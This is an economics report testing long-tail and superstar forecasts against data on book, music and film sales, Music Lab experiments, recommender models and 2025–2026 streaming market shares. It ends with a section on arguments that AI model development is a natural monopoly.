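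The older method of fitting these data drew a single straight line through logged sales and logged ranks, with an exponent of 0.555. The newer method let the slope change at three points, at roughly ranks 131,000, 258,000 and 451,000, and used a count model that could include weeks without a sale. The exponent was 0.78 up to the first point, then 1.16, then 1.22, and 1.68 for the most obscure books. Sales fell more and more steeply down the ranking, which a single power law cannot reproduce.

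The published coefficients give these weekly sales for a single book:

| Amazon sales rank | Straight line | Refitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 138 copies | 653 copies |
| 10,000 | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The two curves agree at rank 100,000 and diverge on both sides of it. A book that sells 0.14 copies a week sells about one copy every seven weeks. The older method leaves out the six weeks without a sale and counts only the week with one, so it makes obscure books look much more popular than they are. This raises the right-hand end of the line, and because the line must be straight, the left-hand end is too low for the best-sellers.

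Adding up the areas under the two curves reproduces both published shares for the tail, the books ranked beyond 100,000, if the catalogue has about five million books. On the straight line, the tail sells about 3.15 million copies a week and the higher-ranked books sell 0.66 million, so the tail has 82.57% of sales. On the refitted curve, the tail sells about 0.72 million copies and the higher-ranked books sell 1.24 million, so the tail's share is 36.7%. More than half of all sales on the straight line come from books ranked beyond one million, where there were few observations and most weeks had no sales.

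The exponent also explains why the error grows with the catalogue. If the exponent stays below 1, total sales grow without limit as titles are added, and the tail's share approaches 100%. With ten million books, the straight line would give the tail about 87%. If the exponent rises above 1 in the far tail, each additional million books adds less and less. The refitted curve would give the tail about 38% with ten million books, and less than 40% however many more Amazon added. A small error in the slope, or extending a slope measured where data are plentiful to where they are scarce, can therefore greatly change the estimate of the tail's share.

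Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that the 39% estimate for 2000 was probably too high for the same reason, so the drop to 36.7% doesn't show that the tail shrank. Their evidence that it grew comes from matching a subset of the 2008 data to the ranks in the 2000 sample and fitting a straight line to each year. On those lines, books ranked beyond about 15,000 sold more copies in 2008 than in 2000, and more popular books sold fewer.

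The second half of that result, that Amazon's popular books lost sales, is hard to believe, because the economists' own market figures show Americans spending at least five times as much on books online in 2008 as in 2000. A likelier explanation is that the straight line is too low for best-sellers. Amazon also changed its ranking system in 2004, which is another reason to doubt the result. The tail may well have grown, but this comparison is weak evidence of it.

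The refitted curve still has to estimate sales of the top 70 books, because the highest-ranked book in the sample was at 71. Those estimated sales make up about 8.5% of the curve's total. If the top 70 actually sold more than the curve estimates, the tail's share would be below 36.7%.

The economists estimated that niche books benefited buyers by $3.93 billion to $5.04 billion in 2008, five times their estimate for 2000. The increase came mainly from the growth of online bookselling, from 6% of book purchases to between 21% and 30%, and the size of the tail contributed little.

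### What a common measure would have settled

Anderson and Elberse agreed on every number in the Rhapsody data. If they had also agreed in advance on how many songs counted as the head, they would have had little to argue about except whether a tail of that size was worth a company's money. Much of the Netflix dispute was also about definitions. Hits lost share, and the catalogue grew faster than demand. Anyone who accepts both findings can use absolute or relative share, depending on the purpose.

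Other disagreements would have survived any choice of measure. Amazon's niche books had one true share of its sales in 2008, which the company knew and did not publish, and 82.57% and 36.7% could not both be right. Whether people enjoyed obscure titles more than popular ones was also a factual question. Anderson's theory needed them to, and the ratings at both Quickflix and Netflix pointed the other way. (People who seek out obscure films may be harsher judges, though at Quickflix the heaviest renters also gave unusually high ratings to hits.)

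Anderson defined the tail as the titles that physical shops did not stock, so its size could be measured too. It had roughly 42% to 47% of plays at Rhapsody in 2006 and about 15% of ratings at Netflix. At Amazon, books beyond the range of a large shop had about 37% of sales in 2008. Niche titles had become a substantial part of each market, but hits still had the larger share in all three.

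## Why buyers gathered on a few titles, and why winners were hard to predict

Sales records cover only one history of a market, so nobody can tell from them whether the same titles would win if the market started again. In 2004 three researchers at Columbia University built a small music market they could restart.

### Eight runs of the same market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes two successive experiments on a website, later known as Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The experiments drew 14,341 participants in total, most of them from a website for teenagers. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people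 each, and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference between their final charts came from chance and from visitors' influence on one another.

In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, it listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. Visitors who could see the download counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most downloaded song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

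Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average gap between two songs' market shares divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has everything. With 48 songs the average share is about 2.1%, so a Gini of 0.5 means that two songs picked at random differ by about 2.1 percentage points. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the figures:

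| | Experiment 1 (grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini with download counts, range over eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The market became more concentrated when visitors could see other people's choices, and more so when those choices were displayed more prominently. In Rosen's theory, a star's large lead comes from small differences in quality, but here part of the lead came from visitors copying one another.

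The researchers also measured unpredictability by taking the gap in a song's market share between each pair of worlds and averaging it over all 28 pairs, then over the 48 songs. A score of 0 would mean that each song had the same market share in every world. The score was higher in the worlds with download counts than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. It was also about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

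Quality still affected how well songs did. Salganik and colleagues found that songs that did best in the group without download counts rarely did badly in the other groups, and the worst songs rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, used the ranked list again. Inequality was about the same as in the second experiment, but the order of the songs changed. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, and it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. By contrast, the switch to a ranked list between the first two experiments had raised the typical Gini from about 0.34 to 0.50 while the songs' average ranks hardly moved (a correlation of 0.93), though those ranks are averages over eight worlds and a real market has only one.

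A forecaster who knew how the site displayed popularity could therefore have predicted roughly how concentrated downloads would be, but not which songs would win. Salganik and Watts tested how much advance information would improve a forecast of each song's share. Their baseline forecast gave all 48 songs the same share, and they added up its errors across the songs. In predicting the second experiment, knowing what its participants chose without seeing any counts cut the total error by 16%, while knowing the chart from one world of the third experiment cut it by 2%. In predicting the third experiment, knowing what people chose without counts cut the error by 38%, while a chart from the second experiment raised it by 3%. They regarded these figures as only suggestive because they had not designed the experiments for this purpose.

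Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have far more than 48 songs, along with critics, radio and advertising. A company that can buy attention might also make its own forecast come true, but overall demand could fall as a result. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a further experiment in which false download counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

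### Recommendations and search

Recommendation software can make popular titles more popular, although Anderson had expected it to lead buyers away from hits. The most common kind, collaborative filtering, suggests what similar customers have already bought, so it can reinforce popularity much as a download count does. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) models the consequences in a simple form.

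Customers arrive one at a time and buy either a white product or a black one. Without advice, each would choose white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and each customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The next customer therefore buys white with probability p(1 − r) + r while white leads, and p(1 − r) while it trails.

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. White gets 85% of purchases while it leads and 35% while it trails, so whichever product is ahead tends to stay ahead. Without recommendations, white would settle at 70% of sales, but with them it ends at 85% in about 73% of cases and at 35% in the rest. A few early sales can therefore leave the product that most customers prefer permanently behind. If p is 0.55 and r is 0.75, white ends with either 89% or 14% of sales, so the market becomes very concentrated whichever product wins.

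Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, using working recommendation algorithms. A basic collaborative filter raised the average Gini from 0.72 to 0.81. A version that penalizes popular products raised it only to 0.74 and made sales more varied in 16% of the runs. That version still relies on past sales, so it has little or no chance of suggesting a product that hardly anyone has bought.

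Customers may not notice the narrowing, because each of them may be buying a wider range than before. If ten readers each buy only books by a different favourite author, each author has 10% of sales. Suppose a recommender then introduces all ten readers to the same eleventh author, and they divide their purchases equally between the old favourite and the new one. Each reader now buys books by two authors instead of one, but the most popular author's share of sales has risen from 10% to 50%.

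Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, found the opposite effect at a clothing retailer that sold through a website and a printed catalogue. Website sales were less concentrated on a few products than catalogue sales. Both channels offered the same products at the same prices, so a larger selection could not explain the difference. They attributed it partly to customers needing less time and effort to find products on the website.

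Fleder and Hosanagar, who knew an earlier version of this work, called the difference slight and pointed out that it did not isolate the effect of recommendations. The two results are compatible because one compares the same shop with and without recommendations, while the other compares a website, including its search box, with a paper catalogue. Fleder and Hosanagar themselves expected sales to become more varied where recommendations replaced best-seller lists, which favour popular products even more strongly.

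### Ordinary customers and large catalogues

If a few enthusiasts made most of the purchases in the tail, a shop could ignore the tail and lose only those customers. *Anatomy of the Long Tail* (Goel, Broder and colleagues, 2010) tested whether they did, using nearly 100 million film ratings from Netflix and more than 700 million song ratings from Yahoo! Music. It treated each person's ratings as a list of what that person wanted, and calculated how much of the list a large physical shop could supply from the 3,000 most popular films or the 50,000 most popular songs.

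| | Netflix | Yahoo! Music |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings outside the shop's stock | 13% | 34% |
| Users whose whole list the shop could supply | 11% | 5% |
| Users for whom it could supply at least 90% | 63% | 32% |

Almost everyone wanted something obscure, though most people only occasionally. The shop could have supplied 90% of the list for 63% of Netflix users. If people had picked films purely in proportion to popularity, that share would have been only 14%, so many of the 63% must have had a definite preference for hits.

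Small additions to the stock can therefore be worth more than their own sales. Raising the number of films from 3,000 to 3,500 would cover another 2% of demand, but it would raise the share of users who could find at least 90% of what they wanted from 63% to 70%. If people choose a service by that standard, it gains a ninth more potential customers, who would also use it to watch hits. Goel and colleagues called this the convenience of one-stop shopping. They did not observe anyone changing service, and they chose the 90% threshold themselves, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

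These figures strengthen Anderson's argument that the long tail favours large distributors, because they suggest that nearly every buyer sometimes has unusual tastes.

The music ratings also weaken one of Elberse's objections to the long tail. Film customers gave lower ratings to obscure titles, but Yahoo! Music users rated the most obscure songs slightly higher than the most popular ones. This is probably partly because the people who find and rate an obscure song are often already inclined to like it.

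### Which costs fell

Buyers' behaviour is only half of the explanation, because producers decide how many titles to make and how much to spend on each. Weeds (2011), in *Superstars and the Long Tail*, modelled how digital technology affects those decisions. In her simplest version, each producer sells one title. Reaching quality v costs a fixed amount, ½γv², where γ measures how expensive quality is, and each copy costs a further c to distribute. A parameter t measures how strongly buyers prefer titles close to their own taste. Producers enter until none can make a profit, which gives:

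number of producers: N = 4γt + 1

quality of each title: v = 1/(γN)

Neither formula includes the distribution cost c. When c falls, it falls for every producer, and competing producers pass the entire saving on to buyers. Profit per copy stays the same, so nobody has a new reason to enter the market or spend more on quality. This result assumes a fixed number of buyers. Weeds represents access to foreign audiences separately, as a fall in t, which leaves fewer producers making better titles.

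A fall in the cost of quality does change the market, by reducing the number of producers. Suppose there are ten producers and γ halves, perhaps because special effects become cheaper. Each producer gets more quality for its money and spends more to keep up with its rivals, and these larger fixed costs leave room for fewer producers. By the formulas, N falls from 10 to 5.5, and each remaining producer spends about 6.6 times as much on quality.

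Weeds then allowed for two kinds of producer. A basic one, such as someone making videos at home, pays a fixed cost F and cannot improve its title. A high-quality one, such as a studio, pays a larger fixed cost K and can spend more on top. Suppose digital tools reduce F but leave K alone:

1. Basic titles can now break even on smaller sales, so more of them enter.
2. They take buyers from the studios, and fewer studios can cover their costs.
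3. Each surviving studio has a larger share of the market. Quality spending is a fixed cost, so a studio with more sales finds it worthwhile to spend more.

The example below uses her formulas, with γ and t chosen so that the market begins with 21 titles.

| | F is half of K | F is a quarter of K |
|---|---|---|
| Number of basic titles | 10 | 29 |
| Number of high-quality titles | 11 | 2 |
| Market share of each basic title | 3.1% | 2.7% |
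| Market share of each high-quality title | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Quality spending per high-quality title (first column = 1) | 1 | 3 |

The two biggest titles' share of sales rises from 12% to 22%, a superstar effect, while the top 11 titles' share falls from 69% to 46%, a long-tail effect. The same fall in costs produces both, so a researcher would report one or the other depending on how many top titles they counted. In Weeds's general result, the combined share of the high-quality titles can rise or fall. If K falls instead of F, the number of titles shrinks because each additional studio displaces more than one basic producer.

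Weeds thought cheap home recording explained the growth of niche music, but her model predicts larger investment in hits, which had not really appeared in music. The number of albums selling at least 500,000 copies fell from more than 1,000 in 2002 to about 600 in 2005. She suggested that piracy might have discouraged investment. She thought films fit the model better, based on evidence from Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, but the switch from tape to disc makes that evidence hard to interpret. A forecast based on her model has to specify which cost is changing. This also applies to AI, where the cost of training frontier models has been rising.

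### More releases and unexpected hits

In Weeds's model, producers know before they enter whether they can make a high-quality title. Record companies often do not, which makes additional releases more valuable. Suppose nine songs would sell 100, 60, 40, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 thousand copies if released, and a label can afford to release three. A label with perfect foresight picks the first three. If costs then fall and it releases the other six, they add only 29,000 sales. A label that has to guess might start with the songs that would sell 100, 10 and 3 thousand. The other six then add 116,000 sales, because two of them are hits it overlooked.

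Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated the size of this effect for recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. They inferred how much buyers valued each song from 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries. For American releases, they also estimated the appeal an investor could have predicted from information such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label. They then removed two-thirds of the new songs to imitate the smaller catalogue that higher costs would have allowed, in one version dropping the songs with the lowest expected appeal and in the other those with the lowest actual appeal.

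Consumers gained nearly 20 times as much from having the full catalogue in the first version as in the second. Overall welfare, which also counts sellers' revenue and subtracts the cost of making the songs, rose more than 10 times as much. Aguiar and Waldfogel called the larger gain the long tail in production, and the smaller one corresponds to the usual benefit of extra shelf space.

The multiple is high partly because the shelf-space gain is small. An earlier draft by Aguiar and Waldfogel put the multiple at more than fifteen. It changed little when they altered their assumptions about demand, but it depends heavily on how well record companies can predict success. If the companies predict better than the forecasting model does, the multiple is too high.

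Buyers also have to find the good songs among three times as many releases. Aguiar and Waldfogel infer that they do, because independent labels and new artists took a growing share of best-sellers. But Elberse's earlier figures, for 2005 to 2007, showed independent artists losing ground among the more popular titles. If Aguiar and Waldfogel's evidence is right, much of the benefit of cheap production came from songs that became hits, and buyers could have enjoyed it even if sales had stayed as concentrated as before.

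## What streaming changed, 2012 to 2026, and how the predictions scored

The early studies measured a market of discs, downloads and a few small subscription services. In 2024 streaming brought in 61% of the world's recorded music revenue, according to MIDiA Research's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth* (2025). Subscribers can play almost any recording at no extra cost, which is close to the condition under which Anderson expected demand to move to niches. The streaming figures also cover producers and distributors, which the early studies mostly left out.

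### Titles: 253 million tracks

The *2025 Year-End Music Report* from Luminate, which supplies the data for Billboard's charts, counts 253 million audio tracks and 5.1 trillion streams worldwide in 2025. About 88% of the tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer, and nearly half had ten or fewer.

Luminate sorts the tracks into tiers by number of streams, but it gives a share of listening for only one group, the 541,000 tracks with 1 million to 50 million streams each, which had 49.4%. The other shares below are derived from the limits of its tiers.

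In the top group, 29 tracks had at least a billion streams, another 192 had at least 500 million, another 4,900 had at least 100 million and another 7,200 had at least 50 million. These 12,300 tracks must have had at least 975 billion streams, or 19% of the total. By the same method, tracks below 1 million streams must have had at least 547 billion, or 11%. Subtracting that and the 49.4% leaves at most 40% for the top group.

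| Streams per track in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 12,300 | 19% to 40% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 49.4% |
| Fewer than 1 million | 252 million | 11% to 31% |

Tracks outside the 12,300 biggest get 60% to 81% of listening. That favours Anderson, since 12,300 songs is about a third of what Wal-Mart stocked in 2004. But the top two rows together contain only 0.2% of all tracks and get 69% to 89% of listening, which favours Elberse. Anderson and Elberse could have argued over these figures as they did over Rhapsody's.

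Rhapsody's 2006 records also allow a rough comparison over time. Its top 10,000 tracks, 1% of its catalogue, had 32% of plays. The top 12,300 tracks had between 19% and 40% in 2025, so the share held by a similar number of top tracks may have risen or fallen. The share held by roughly the top 1% of tracks clearly rose. About 1.1% of tracks had 100,000 streams or more in 2025, and the tier limits imply that they had at least 86% of listening.

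The hits would have lost much more of their share if the demand curve had not changed. Under the approximation that the top K of N titles have a share (K/N)^(1−a) of sales, Rhapsody's 32% implies an exponent a of about 0.75. With the same exponent and 253 million tracks, the top 12,300 would have about 9% of listening, less than half the smallest share consistent with the tiers. The catalogue grew about 250-fold, but most of the extra tracks drew almost no listeners.

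Rhapsody was one American service, while Luminate's figures cover the whole world, which makes listening look more spread out. If ten equally large countries each gave half of their listening to ten national hits, and no song was a hit in two countries, the worldwide top ten would have only 5% of listening. Real markets are partly like this. In India, for example, local artists have 84% of streams, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). Some of the 60% to 81% therefore comes from songs that are niche worldwide but hits at home.

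Anderson defined the tail as songs beyond the 39,000 that Wal-Mart stocked. With the same cutoff, the tier limits put the tail's share of listening in 2025 between 40% and 70%. The tail may have overtaken the head, but the range is too wide to tell.

Most of the catalogue's growth is still in tracks that few people play. Streaming services received 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025, and tracks with 100 streams or fewer made up 86% of the year's net increase of about 38 million. The number of tracks above 50 million streams rose by about 1,000, or 9%, close to the 9.6% growth in total listening. Luminate counts each recording separately, so a remix or live version that nobody plays still adds a track and raises relative share, the portion of listening that goes to a fixed top percentage of tracks.

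The hits and the far tail could both have gained at the expense of titles in between, as Marginal Revolution suggested in 2008. *Increasing returns to information in digital music downloads* (Duch-Brown and Martens, 2013), marked as a preliminary draft, examined 7.6 billion downloads in 18 countries from 2006 to 2011. It plotted logged downloads against logged rank and estimated how far the curve bent away from a straight line. A negative estimate means that middle-ranked songs sold more than a straight line between the two ends would predict. In one version, the estimate moved from −0.193 in 2006 to −0.147 in 2011, so the middle lost ground to both ends.

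Duch-Brown and Martens also found that the bend was smaller where either the 100 biggest songs or the songs with five downloads or fewer had a larger share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated the bend and the shares from the same downloads. Their middle group is also very broad. Luminate's tracks with 1 million to 50 million streams account for half of all listening, but they are in the top 0.2% of the catalogue, so they are a middle group only compared with global hits.

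### Producers: many uploads, less of the money

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three record groups known as the majors, delivered 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, down from 8% in 2024. Luminate's figure includes their distribution arms. Independent companies and artists who release their own music delivered the rest.

The majors still collect most of the money. MIDiA Research put Universal's 2024 revenue at $10.5 billion out of a total of $36.2 billion, or 29%, and Sony's share at 21.7%. Other labels had 29.7%. The 8.2 million self-releasing artists had $2.0 billion, or about 5.5%, an average of $244 each. That leaves about 14% for Warner and gives the three majors about 65% together. The majors' squared shares add up to an HHI of about 1,500, and thousands of small labels add little to it, so the market would count as moderately concentrated under the American guidelines.

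The majors' position weakened for years. Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2026) tracks their share of plays on Spotify, the largest music subscription service, combined with that of Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent companies. The combined share fell from 87% in 2017 to 71% in 2024 as labels and distributors outside the group gained ground. Music Business Worldwide attributes part of the change to the growth of artists who earn a living well below the top of the charts. This long-tail effect among producers is much larger than anything Elberse saw in 2005 to 2007.

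Independent labels have little share of the biggest hits. The majors handled all of Spotify's ten most-played songs and ten most-played albums in 2025. In the United States, Luminate found that independents had about 5% of the streams of tracks with 100 million to 500 million streams in early 2026, and a growing share in the tiers further down. Elberse had warned small labels about the market for the biggest hits.

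A different count makes the independents look much stronger. They earned half of all Spotify royalties in 2025, according to *Spotify now represents one-third of the music industry's total recorded revenue* (2026), and Spotify (2026) put the total at more than $11 billion. Yet companies outside the majors and Merlin had only 28% of plays. If royalties roughly follow plays, the other 22 points must come from independents who reach Spotify through Merlin or through a major's distribution arm. On that assumption, the majors own about half of what people play and distribute a good deal more. An analyst who measures "producers" has to choose whether to credit the majors with only the music they own or with all the music they distribute.

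The decline may have stopped in 2025, when the majors and Merlin regained a percentage point on Spotify, reaching 72%. MIDiA Research's *Music Market Shares* (2026) found that labels outside the majors gained share of total revenue that year but lost share when merchandise, concerts and branding are excluded. Self-releasing artists also lost share, because streaming services had introduced payment rules that favour established artists, such as paying nothing for tracks below a minimum number of plays.

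The majors have also bought competitors. Universal took full control of PIAS, a leading European independent with 19 offices, in October 2024. *Les majors de la musique font leur marché chez les indés* (Astor, 2026) describes similar purchases on several continents. Music Business Worldwide lists the PIAS deal among the possible reasons for the majors' recovery on Spotify. An acquisition raises the buyer's share even if listeners don't change their habits, and none of the forecasts from 1981 to 2006 included this effect.

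The majors dominate North America and Europe, but MIDiA Research describes them as minor players in much of the rest of the world, where most new subscribers live. Their worldwide share could therefore fall as those markets grow, even if they keep their share in North America and Europe.

The best evidence for books is older and comes only from France. Peltier, Benhamou and Toure studied sales of 170,000 literature and comics titles from about 4,000 publishers between 2004 and 2010. The four largest publishers lost about 10% of their market share, and online sales were less concentrated than sales in shops. In literature, the smallest publishers gained most from the leaders' losses online. In comics, the gains went to the publishers just behind the leaders, and readers kept buying best-sellers both online and in shops, perhaps because television series promoted the same titles. Peltier and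 colleagues called the overall effect light but not negligible.

### Distributors: a few large services

Most music subscribers use one of five services. Music Business Worldwide's *The music industry is closing in on a billion global subscribers* (2026) reports MIDiA Research's estimates for the end of 2025, when there were 921.6 million subscribers. Spotify had 31.4% of them, Tencent Music 13.8%, Apple Music 12.6%, YouTube Music 12.4% and Amazon Music 8.5%.

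In American video streaming, Netflix is further ahead. It had 57% of the time viewers spent on streaming services' original films and series in the first half of 2026, according to Luminate. Amazon's Prime Video had 11%, Hulu and Disney+, which share an owner, had 9% combined, and Paramount+ had 7%. Netflix had 40% on Luminate's wider measure for 2025, which also includes new series from the traditional television networks when people stream them.

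| Market | Largest share | CR4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music subscriptions, worldwide, end of 2025 | Spotify, 31.4% | 70% | 1,560 to 1,725 |
| US viewing of streaming originals, first half of 2026 | Netflix, 57% | 84% | about 3,570 |
| US viewing of streaming originals and new network series, 2025 | Netflix, 40% | 84% | about 2,350 |

The HHI for music is a range because the shares of the smaller services are unknown. The HHI also depends on treating the world as one market. Tencent's customers are mainly in China, where Spotify does not operate. Without Tencent, Spotify's share would be 36% and the HHI would be at least 1,845, just above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

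The choice of market matters even more for video. By mid-2026, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO Max, had proposed a merger. If the market is streaming originals alone, combining Paramount+ and HBO Max would add about 56 points to the HHI, below the 100 points at which American agencies presume harm. If the market also includes network series, the merger would add about 175 points. Neither market includes older films and series, which get nearly four times as many streaming hours as originals. Netflix's originals account for only about 11% of all the film and television hours that Americans stream on the major services.

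Netflix's 57% was lower than a year earlier, and shares have shifted in music too. Apple Music fell from 18.4% of the world's music subscribers in 2020 to 12.6% in 2025, while YouTube Music rose from 7.9% to 12.4%. MIDiA Research's *Music subscriber market shares Q4 2025* (2026) calls the market increasingly "multipolar". The ranking of the large music services has changed more than the list of which services are large.

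Search is far more concentrated. In August 2024 an American federal court found that Google had handled nearly 90% of the country's search queries in 2020, up from 80% in 2009. Spotify, which sells advertising itself, said in its annual report for 2025 that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon have a significant competitive advantage in online advertising, citing their large sales forces, their traffic and their own advertising technology. It added that they have a significant impact on prices.

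### Why carrying everything favoured large distributors

A music service pays rights holders mainly according to what people play, so a track that nobody plays costs it little more than storage. Every large service can therefore carry almost everything, and a new one has to do the same. Goel and colleagues showed that most people want something obscure now and then, but a complete catalogue can't set a service apart from others with the same tracks.

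A streaming service can set itself apart by helping people find things in its catalogue. In its annual report, Spotify describes personalised recommendations as a key difference from its competitors, and says they depend partly on collecting and analysing large amounts of user data. Rarely played tracks make size more valuable here. If one subscriber in a million plays a certain track, a service with 290 million subscribers, about Spotify's number, has 290 listeners whose other choices it can compare. A service with 3 million has three, too few to learn much from. The recommendation software is also a fixed cost, so the larger service pays less for it per subscriber.

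Companies have reasons to stress advantages of this kind to investors. Apple's decline shows that money and a full catalogue are not enough. YouTube Music's growth suggests that an existing audience is another advantage. MIDiA Research counts people who subscribe to YouTube's wider paid service and also use its music app. Spotify warned investors that Apple, Alphabet and Amazon could favour their own services through features built into their devices and operating systems.

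Film catalogues shrank instead. Netflix reported 55,000 DVD titles in 2005, while Luminate estimates that the major American streaming services together offered about 19,000 older titles and 7,000 originals in 2026, though the two counts may define a title differently. A rental firm could buy any DVD and lend it out, but a streaming service needs a licence for each title and usually pays for it whether or not many people watch. Licence fees replaced the cost of shelf space that Anderson expected the internet to remove. Netflix built its lead in originals by paying for exclusive programmes and spreading their cost over a large audience.

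This difference affects multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once. A household that wants two exclusive series may pay for two video services, but it has little reason to pay for two music services with the same tracks. Exclusive titles can therefore leave room for several distributors even when one has most of the viewing.

Search and advertising are closer to music. Google can sell ads to millions of small firms that no television channel could have served profitably, as Anderson noted in 2004. Each firm adds little revenue, so the business works only for a company that has automated its ad sales and has enough traffic to show the ads to suitable people.

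### The scorecard

The scores below use the layer and measure that best fit each forecast, or a substitute where the ideal figure is missing.

| Forecast | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen (1981): cheap reproduction lets the best serve everyone | Right on relative share only | In music, 0.2% of tracks take 69% to 89% of listening, but the share of the top 12,300 is not clearly higher than that of Rhapsody's top 10,000 in 2006 |
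| Frank and Cook (1995): winner-take-all markets spread | Wrong for producers; right for titles on relative share only | The majors and Merlin fell from 87% to 72% of Spotify plays, and the top four French publishers lost share |
| Shirky (2003): popularity feeds on itself, so the gap between first and median grows | Right | The most-played track of 2025 had more than a billion streams, and the median track had fewer than 100 |
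| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2003 and 2006): online variety feeds niche demand | Right for the whole book trade only | Niche titles bought online rose from about 2% of all book sales in 2000 to between 8% and 11% in 2008, but their share of Amazon's own sales did not clearly rise |
| Wired (2004): niches outsell hits | Wrong for books and films; undecided for music | The tail had about 37% at Amazon in 2008 and 15% at Netflix in 2005, and it has between 40% and 70% of music streams now |
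| The Marketing Society (2006): the demand curve flattens | Right on absolute share, and only for films | Netflix's top 500 fell from 70.8% to 48.3% of ratings between 2000 and 2005, while the music figures fit either a rise or a fall |
| Anderson (2006): Rhapsody's tail equals its head by 2011 | Undecided | The tail had 42% to 47% of Rhapsody's plays in 2006, and the figure for all music services in 2025 could lie on either side of half |
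| Wired (2004): successful internet firms aggregate the tail | Right for music and search; wrong for film | Spotify and its rivals carry nearly everything, but Netflix leads with a much smaller catalogue than it had on DVD |

The score for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' prediction is niche titles' share of online sales multiplied by online shops' share of all book sales. This figure rose almost entirely because people moved to online shops, so a forecaster who watched only how Amazon's sales were spread across titles would have missed the rise.

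Shirky's score is based on a comparison within one year, because there is no long data series for the ratio he described. The direction of change is still hard to doubt. Tens of millions of new tracks are released every year and get almost no listeners, which pulls the median down, while 29 tracks reached a billion streams in 2025. However, Shirky was writing about weblogs, which lacked the professional promotion that music has.

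Rosen's score is the least certain, because his theory concerns performers' incomes and the music figures here mostly count tracks. A single star can reach more people than in 1981. An album by Taylor Swift sold the equivalent of more than 4 million copies in the United States in its first week in October 2025, the largest release ever. But a star's audience can grow while the star's share of the total shrinks. Rihanna, the most downloaded artist in the 18 countries Duch-Brown and Martens studied, had close to 60 million downloads from 2006 to 2011, or 0.8% of the market.

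## Forecasts that a few firms would control AI models, 2022 to 2026

The major record companies lost market share while recording and distributing music became cheap. But forecasters who expect a few companies to control AI models start from the rising cost of training a frontier model.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divided the output. Economists call the cost function of such a market subadditive. Railways and electricity grids are the usual examples, because a second track or set of wires mostly duplicates the first.

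Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. The most likely cases were those with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects, which make a product better as more people use it. The first application in a market gets data from real customers before its rivals, and can use that data to improve, attract more customers and collect more data.

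Narechania also conceded that software has a small fixed cost compared with a power plant, that two song recommenders can coexist if one matches genres and the other matches lyrics, and that railways lost much of their monopoly when lorries arrived. Goldstein and Salib (2026) quote these concessions in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* to argue against the theory.

The forecast became firmer after ChatGPT's release. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expected that in some fields, and perhaps many, one or a few large models would emerge for each class of application, such as text or images. They pointed out that websites such as Reddit had begun charging for data that developers had previously collected for free.

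Vipra and Korinek had made the most direct forecast in 2023, that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Besides economies of scale, they stressed economies of scope: the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer can spread one training run over many industries. They also thought that three scarce inputs would keep newcomers out:

- **Computing power.** Better models need more of it, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips.
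- **Data.** Developers were running out of good public text, which favoured companies with large private collections.
- **Talent.** A newcomer has to hire people from the leading developers, who will rarely move to a weaker company without a large pay rise.

These shortages matter less for weaker models, which need fewer chips and less specialised engineers. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected few suppliers of frontier models and intense competition among suppliers of weaker ones.

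### When one developer is cheapest

The table gives the average cost of a query if one, two or four developers divide the market equally. Each developer again spends $1 billion on training and one cent on serving each query.

| Paid queries in the whole market | One developer | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 | $2.01 | $4.01 |
| 100 billion | 2 cents | 3 cents | 5 cents |
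| 1 trillion | 1.1 cents | 1.2 cents | 1.4 cents |

One developer is cheapest in every row, so this market is a natural monopoly at any size. But as the market grows, the increase in its total cost from adding a second developer falls from 99% to 50% and then to 9%. Customers in a large market might be willing to pay 9% more to have a choice.

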